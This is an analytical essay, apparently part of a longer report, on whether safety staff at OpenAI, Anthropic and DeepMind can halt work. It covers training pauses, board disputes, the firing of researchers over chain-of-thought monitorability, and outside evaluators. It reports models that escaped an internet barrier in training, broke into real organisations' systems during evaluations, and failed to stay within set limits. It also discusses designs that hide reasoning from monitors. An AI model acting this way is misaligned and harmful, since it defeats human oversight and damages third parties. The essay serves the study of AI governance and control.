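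On 20 September a model in training bypassed the barrier separating it from the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has also built what it calls a control room, which can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on each research project to shut itself down. The control room does more for the standing of safety staff if they can give that order themselves.

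In August, TNW had proposed a test of whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. OpenAI disclosed the September stop itself, but the news about its next model came from The Wall Street Journal. According to Reuters, the Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits that people had set for it.

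This is the clearest known case of a safety finding holding back a product at OpenAI. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it held the model back and said it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds more like a postponement than a cancellation. Like Amodei's account of the delayed first Claude, the post attributes the decision to "we," so it doesn't establish whether safety staff could stop the release themselves or persuaded an executive who could.

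OpenAI's newer procedures make safety reviews more regular. A model must now pass one before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. For most models, these required reviews come earlier than those the old framework emphasised. But the post says only that the resulting decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, and it doesn't give the group a veto.

### Anthropic's pauses

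After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

The capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy didn't oblige it to do this, because none of them covers hacking. Williams and Freund had noticed that the February revision removed the old policy's references to cyber operations, and they guessed that Anthropic no longer thought such risks likely to cause a catastrophe. Less than six months later, Anthropic had to stop some of its work because of hacking by models.

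The summer pause therefore counts in favour of Anthropic's leaders, who stopped some work when they could probably have argued that their policy allowed it to continue. It is weaker evidence of their safety staff's power, because staff would have had trouble finding a threshold to cite if the leaders had wanted to carry on. The staff's standing would be easier to judge if we knew which employees recommended the pause and whether anyone had recommended a longer one.

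### Why the companies paused

Altman's belief long predates 2026, so it can't by itself explain why OpenAI's pauses came within a few months of one another that year, but it could in combination with new evidence. A leader who, like Amodei, thought a pause made little sense in 2023 should become more willing to stop as models grow stronger, and evidence like Astra's test results should persuade them. But a company can also pause without such a leader, as Zuckerberg's delay of Muse shows.

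Public incidents fit the timing better. OpenAI told reporters that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but it announced them only a month after discovering its role in the attack. An incident can teach a company something as well as embarrass it. Business Today reports that OpenAI said the attack had made it realise that its safety assumptions weren't strong enough.

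The new monitoring gives this some support. According to TNW, it uses about 20% extra computing power on the most capable training runs, which would be an expensive way to improve the company's image, since customers never see those runs. OpenAI's response to the September escape also supports it, because the company stopped its most capable models altogether even though the escape gave a model only limited access to the internet. Still, executives who had spent the summer explaining one attack had good reason to avoid another, whether or not they thought AI might kill everyone.

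Legal exposure explains a held-back release better than it explains a pause in training. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and in it commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. This commitment would have given its lawyers a reason to support shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But the framework mainly applies to models that OpenAI has released outside the company, and covers internal models only in some cases.

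If an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the victim may sue under ordinary liability law, whether or not any AI law applies. TNW reports that House Democrats had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers about rogue agents. So legal and political pressure probably contributed to the training pauses, but mainly because there had been incidents.

The planned share sales could have given OpenAI a reason either to keep releasing models or to pause. Its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August, and investors considering its shares would want that growth to continue. But another attack would probably alarm them more than a late product. Because the sales could explain either decision, they don't help much in choosing between the other explanations. At most, the sales may help to explain why OpenAI was so willing to describe its new precautions in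 public.

Competition may also have mattered, since Anthropic's summer pause seems to have overlapped with OpenAI's. The overlap lowers *s* in the earlier formula, so leaders could pause in August and still accept the race argument.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain without some real concern about the model. OpenAI reportedly found the problem in its own tests before release, and there is no public sign that the model had attacked anyone. In mid-November, well after the August pauses, OpenAI was still citing it as an example of a model it had held back. But GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so the company was giving up only an improvement to a product it could keep selling.

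## Whether boards have backed safety concerns against management

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so it can protect safety staff even when commercial pressure outweighs the executive's belief in catastrophic AI risk.

Directors need accurate information to check executives well, but most of that information comes from the executives themselves. Directors also need the legal authority to act, and enough employees and investors who will accept their decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because they thought he was keeping information from them. They had the legal authority, but most of the staff and the largest investor wouldn't accept the decision, and he was back within five days.

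### The dismissal

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, but it had no vote on the nonprofit's board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined that board in 2018, testified at Musk's trial that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors," Piedmont Exedra reports. By autumn 2023 the other directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Helen Toner of CSET and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

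Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, according to Reuters. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that removing Altman had not seemed feasible until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. The independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying consistently and setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati.

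Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). OpenAI announced the decision the next day, explaining only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

### Candour or safety?

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause." She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley similarly cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

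These complaints are hard to separate from safety concerns. Shivon Zilis, who left the board in early 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication," Khaleej Times reports. Zilis is not neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley also raised Altman's failure to tell the board about the launch. Both women were complaining that the directors didn't know about the launch, not that the chatbot was dangerous, though directors can't ask whether a launch is safe if they don't know about it.

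Another dispute concerned the CSET brief on costly signals, which Toner had co-written. The brief, published in October 2023, compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. The same article on OpenAI's safety record reports that Altman then lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Although the brief was about safety, the complaint was again about a lie. Sutskever, by then no ally of Altman, also disliked the brief. He said in his deposition that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner. So the directors who agreed to dismiss Altman disagreed on whether one of them should publicly criticise OpenAI's safety record.

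Murati put the least weight on safety. She testified that Altman was "not always" candid with her, as Dupré reports, and that he had falsely told her a model could skip the Deployment Safety Board, but she called her concerns "completely management related." In September 2022 she had given Altman a written list of complaints, including that constant panic about projects and goals was causing chaos and that he thought it didn't matter how OpenAI reached its target of $100 million in revenue. Safety staff would probably struggle in a company run like that, but Murati was mostly asking for clear leadership and for Altman to stop undermining her.

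Sutskever's memo also covered the Deployment Safety Board, but he had heard the story from Murati and hadn't checked it with the lawyer concerned. When OpenAI's attorney asked him whether the model had gone through the review, he said he didn't know and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." The memo is therefore weak evidence that anyone broke a safety rule, but it is better evidence of dishonesty because Murati later repeated her part of the story under oath.

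David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, connected the two kinds of complaint. He said that a board can't accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and lies about whether it needed one, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was reasoning from facts that Musk's lawyers hoped to prove, so his testimony isn't evidence that this happened. But his general point is a good one, because directors of a nonprofit whose mission includes safety can't do their job with false information about safety reviews.

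OpenAI's own inquiry, conducted by the law firm WilmerHale, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had removed Altman because they no longer trusted him, rather than because of product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who oversaw the inquiry had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

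OpenAI's directors probably dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour, and some thought it urgent because of what the company was building. McCauley said the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher." During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors just didn't want his "hand on agi." If she was right, his years of warnings about superintelligence had not persuaded them that he should control it. But none of these complaints was a request from a safety team to stop a dangerous model. The board backed Sutskever, who led a safety team, but in his complaints about how Altman ran the company.

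### Altman's account

Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed the conflict on misunderstandings, according to California Insider. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted Altman with the directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. These cautious answers from a defendant don't help much in deciding whom to believe.

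Altman's strongest defence is how the directors handled the evidence. Sutskever's memo suggested people they might want to talk to, but he didn't know whether any of them had done so. It hadn't occurred to him to speak to several of the people it named. He thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced. His evidence also came largely from Murati, so their accusations carry less weight than those of two independent accusers would. Toner and McCauley did have their own experience of Altman, including over the launch of ChatGPT.

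The directors acted in secret because they believed Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he found out. This meant they couldn't test their evidence or win support for the decision before announcing it.

### Why the board had to take him back

Murati was in the best position to explain the decision to the staff, because her complaints had helped bring it about. Instead she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and was soon working to bring Altman back. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati said she had been afraid of the company "completely blowing up." Within two days the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. McCauley testified that the directors had meanwhile heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil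 coup."

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Then Microsoft offered to hire Altman and everyone who worked at OpenAI. The offer made quitting much less risky and the directors' legal authority nearly worthless, since Altman could rebuild the laboratory inside a company where they had no say. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed too, three days after the dismissal was announced, and said publicly that he regretted his part in it. He later denied having worried about his shares, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

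Not all of the 750 people who signed the letter did so out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, the former AGI Readiness employee, signed because she trusted Microsoft less than OpenAI on safety and thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. After Microsoft's offer, she saw a choice between Altman at OpenAI, under some kind of nonprofit board, and Altman at Microsoft without one. Nobody knows how many of the others reasoned as she did and how many were thinking about the share sale.

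The directors considered giving up the company. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit meant to make AI benefit humanity might do better to close than to build something dangerous. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he didn't think OpenAI was in them. With Microsoft ready to hire everyone, closing OpenAI would mostly have moved the work there.

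That same weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. He didn't know which side had suggested it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Altman and Microsoft's executives then helped choose the directors who would oversee him. In texts shown at the trial, they discussed candidates, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, rejected the former Google executive Diane Greene with a "strong, strong no," Mint reports. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience."

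OpenAI's safety staff were arguably worse off than if the board had never acted. They had lost directors who understood AI safety, and the Superalignment team had lost Sutskever, its most influential sponsor. What happened to the last people who complained to the board could also deter others from doing so.

### What the verdict decided

When Musk's lawsuit went to trial, only two claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Both concerned what OpenAI's leaders had done with a nonprofit that Musk had helped to fund. The lawsuit did not ask the court to rule on whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to AP.

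In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

The result left Altman in his job and OpenAI's structure intact. Because the case was decided on the deadline, it didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission or whether Altman had lied to his directors. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe," but the jurors didn't have to choose between Altman and his former directors. The testimony about November 2023 is still valuable evidence, since the witnesses gave it under oath and both sides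 questioned them, but the verdict neither confirms nor discredits it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about two weeks after Leike resigned. Altman was one of its first members, which made it a poor check on him. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

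In 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. (The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose.) The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied that the change was fair to the charity, obtained several commitments on safety:

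- The committee remains part of the Foundation.
- It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
- Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the Group's.

On paper, the committee can veto a model's release, a power OpenAI's safety staff don't have under the Preparedness Framework. Staff and investors would also be more likely to accept a veto than they were to accept the chief executive's dismissal in 2023, because holding back one model is a much smaller step. If executives ignored the committee, the attorneys general could enforce their agreements with OpenAI.

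The committee's weak point is still that it learns about new models largely from the company's leaders. Directors complained in 2023 that they couldn't rely on what their chief executive told them. It would help if safety staff could brief the committee without an executive in the room.

The committee is also less separate from the business than the structure suggests. Taylor chairs both boards, and the two have mostly the same members. Musk's lawyer, Molo, argued to the jury that the Foundation was only nominally in charge. Arguing this served his client, but directors who also oversee the Group's growth may find it hard to set that aside when they consider safety.

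Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the committee has ever stopped a model. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. When OpenAI described holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, it didn't credit the committee. A secret veto can still work, since executives may fix a problem to avoid a veto. But a safety researcher deciding whether to raise a concern has no past case to cite.

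### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it tries to keep its board independent by controlling who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of them. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the number of directors the trust could elect would grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years.

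The trust has used this power to appoint directors including Jay Kreps, the head of the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither is known for work on AI safety. A director doesn't have to be a specialist to insist on hearing from specialists, and Anthropic's founders already know the subject well. But one would expect appointments like these from trustees who get on with management, so they are little evidence of what the trust would do in a dispute.

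The trust can't block a model's release directly. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had chosen, and the model might be out before they finished. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, which was reasonable because nobody had tried a trust like this before. But if the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz says, it protects Anthropic's mission better against outside investors than against the founders.

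The biggest known test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The policy then in force required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust. This requirement did not prevent the change, and the trustees' advice is not public. They may well have agreed with the decision. A trustee who fears catastrophe and accepts the race argument would have the same reason as Amodei to drop the pledge, and the trust would then add no protection for a safety team that disagreed with him.

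### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, on the condition that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. Google never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then spent years seeking stronger oversight. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In 2017, DeepMind's leaders told employees at a staff retreat in Scotland about a plan to separate from Google.

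Google ended the talks about DeepMind's independence in 2021, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff that spring. Senior Google executives would fill most of the seats on the body that reviewed the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, which gave him more influence inside Google but did not make the laboratory independent.

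The negotiations are better evidence of belief than a signature on the extinction statement, because the founders kept asking for limits that Google didn't want. They had little to bargain with because they had already sold the company and depended on Google for money and computing power. They could have resigned, but that would have left the laboratory under Google's control without them.

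## Whether safety staff can object and keep their jobs

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who could negotiate with their owner, a lower-ranking safety researcher can only object. Whether she does may depend on what happened to the last person who tried.

A company can tolerate one kind of objection while punishing another. Safety staff can tell a manager or director that a model is dangerous, speak publicly, or work with outside evaluators. Those evaluators can't judge a model without information that the company normally keeps secret. A leader who fears catastrophe has a reason to allow all three, but may also fear leaks, which would make working with outside evaluators the hardest to tolerate.

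### The 2024 disputes at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He gave his account two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident he sent the memo to some of the directors, and the company gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak concerned another document, a set of ideas about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that people at OpenAI often shared such documents at the time. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because of the security memo.

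An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. His account conflicts with OpenAI's on whether they did, and outsiders can't settle it. But Aschenbrenner doesn't deny sharing the document, so OpenAI could cite that as grounds whether or not it also resented the memo. Any safety researcher who consults outsiders runs the same risk, because her past correspondence probably contains something the rules forbid if read strictly.

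OpenAI also restricted what people could say after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In CSET's terms, his refusal was an extremely costly signal, and it came from an employee rather than a leader.

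Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Kokotajlo kept his stake, and within about a week of the first article, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

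Bad publicity made OpenAI back down. Altman had been warning about superintelligence for nine years by then, yet his company had been using people's savings to discourage them from discussing its conduct. The terms applied to all departing staff, so OpenAI hadn't designed them to silence safety researchers in particular, but those researchers were the most likely to have something alarming to say.

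In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal. A California law in force since January 2026 fills part of that gap by protecting certain safety staff who report a serious danger of catastrophe to the authorities, or to people inside the company who can act on it. It doesn't give the same protection to a researcher who reports a concern to a nonprofit evaluator.

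### How OpenAI came to fire three safety researchers

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn of 2026 grew out of a dispute about *chain-of-thought monitorability*. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well people can use that text to see what a model is doing and why. It gets worse if a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

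All three knew the subject before OpenAI hired them. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They started a joint paper on monitorability in 2025. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's generation.

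In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and nobody seems to have told him to stop.

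After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but people inside the company argued about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued that METR wasn't getting enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's technical contact. If the company knew his views when it chose him, it was quite tolerant of internal disagreement at that point.

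METR's investigators had so little time that they would have depended on such a contact to tell them which records mattered. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a team of three, including Greenblatt, at first had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

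On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the article "confused," though he said publicly that he was worried about a race towards models nobody could monitor. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security staff questioned several employees, including Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October.

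Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, also deny having been the source. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October, they add that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They addressed the letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

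### The case against each of them

Korbak's case concerns how he communicated with METR. He says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels." He had messaged Greenblatt, whom METR had hired for the investigation, on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders also cited the pair's use of Signal's disappearing messages, which are deleted after a set time. Korbak calls this a basic security precaution common throughout Silicon Valley.

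"Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). That answers a charge that he talked to METR, but not a charge that he did so where OpenAI couldn't see. A company with valuable secrets has an ordinary reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Signal wasn't an approved channel, and that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. According to the letter, the company was writing its rules during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. If a written rule against Signal existed when he used it, producing that rule would make OpenAI's case much stronger.

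Balesni had given Greenblatt his proposal on monitorability. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, that he removed company secrets first, and that he kept his managers informed throughout. This closely resembles Aschenbrenner's case. Both men shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing what they thought was sensitive, and both believed this was normal. Whether Balesni broke a rule may depend on whether the version he shared still contained confidential information, and only someone with both versions could check that. Balesni's own explanation is that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests (Associated Press, 2026).

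Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, which has nothing to do with evaluators. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked nearly a year earlier to have it removed, and that the IT department never acted on her request. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to distinguish them from hers. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake, and she says she reported this to the executive within minutes and didn't share what she had read.

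OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but Wang says OpenAI fired her for it. The company may have objected to something she did with what she read, though it hasn't publicly accused her of that. The number of emails is also in dispute, since Wang describes one mistake and says OpenAI described repeated access. A merged inbox could explain both descriptions if she had opened other messages without noticing whose they were. The mail system's logs would probably show what happened.

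### What neither side has documented

OpenAI has publicly said that all three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and didn't connect this to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It hasn't said which policy each person broke, what information was involved, or whether any harm resulted. The three say they never received a written explanation.

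OpenAI may have innocent reasons for saying so little. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect privacy or because they expect a lawsuit, and OpenAI could hardly describe a leaked secret in detail without leaking it again. The researchers haven't published their evidence either. Balesni's case would be much stronger if he published his authorisation and his messages to his managers, or if the director and the executive he says he consulted, whom he hasn't named, confirmed his account. But some of this may be confidential, and publishing it could prove OpenAI's point. The disappearing messages are gone, so nobody can check them for evidence for or against Korbak and Balesni.

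The letter also mentions a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo. The researchers say nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

On the public evidence, OpenAI most likely objected to how Balesni, Korbak and Wang handled information, not to their opinions. A real leak had occurred, OpenAI had to look into it, and it also questioned other people. Since the firings, its research leaders have said they agree with the three about keeping models monitorable. Suspicion of retaliation is still understandable, because each of the three had argued for something that would slow OpenAI down or reduce its secrecy. Balesni wanted limits on new designs, Korbak wanted wider access for METR, and Wang thought AI development was moving too fast. It is much less clear that OpenAI would have fired less troublesome people for the same conduct. The best test would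 be how it treats staff who use Signal with outsiders on matters unrelated to safety, such as recruiting, but nobody has published anything about that.

Their former colleagues have to decide how to act before the motive is clear. Korbak says some have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he has an interest in giving it, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI acted entirely fairly, because someone who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired can only be safe by having fewer conversations. Google's staff had the same problem in 2021, when the company cited confidential documents in firing Margaret Mitchell from its Ethical AI team. The safety researchers seem to have been no better protected than she was in this respect, although OpenAI's chief executive had signed a statement about extinction and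 Google's was not known for that concern.

### Speaking in public

OpenAI has been much more tolerant of alarming opinions. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Wang and staff at other developers signed over the summer, and the petition popularised her term "pacing." There is no sign that OpenAI punished anyone for signing. Wang did lose her job, but hundreds of others had signed the same text.

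This is evidence of tolerance, but the signatories took less risk than someone who objects alone. A company can't easily fire 394 people, particularly after nearly losing its whole staff in 2023. The petition also contained no secrets. By mid-September Altman had said that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, so from then on the signatories were agreeing with their chief executive.

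The fired researchers' testimony is stronger, because they had reason to describe OpenAI as repressive and didn't. They write that until the week of their dismissal, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to draw on independent experts. Former employees are also freer to speak than they were in early 2024. All three researchers criticised OpenAI in public within days of losing their jobs, and the company responded with its own statements.

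Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said publicly that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and nothing suggests that it disciplined him. No dismissals of safety staff like those at OpenAI are publicly known at Anthropic.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to act on one's values, and that people there faced constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He didn't say that Anthropic had punished him for objecting. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause two weeks after his letter, but he didn't give the pledge as a reason for leaving.

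### What staff may tell an evaluator

Both companies have since written terms for outside evaluators, and the terms differ most in what an employee may do without asking first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Its solution was to let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

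Anthropic's agreement with METR gives six METR researchers roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can then say publicly that it disagrees with them.

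On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement starts with a limited task and lists what the assessors will be given to carry it out. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessors can see some very sensitive material, including unreleased models and training data, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

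| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule for information | Open to METR, apart from listed exceptions | Closed, apart from what each agreement allows |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Internal Slack | METR has access to internal systems | No access |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

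The rules on conversations matter most for the job security of OpenAI's staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules keep gossip out of the reports, but they also mean that a researcher with bad news has to expect OpenAI to hear about the conversation, and perhaps to work out that it was with her.

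OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for this kind of assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors also have some independent ways to raise concerns. Transluce can take a dispute over access directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee and will give the committee its full, unredacted findings, which could reveal something executives were keeping from it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly how OpenAI has limited its work as an essential part of the agreement.

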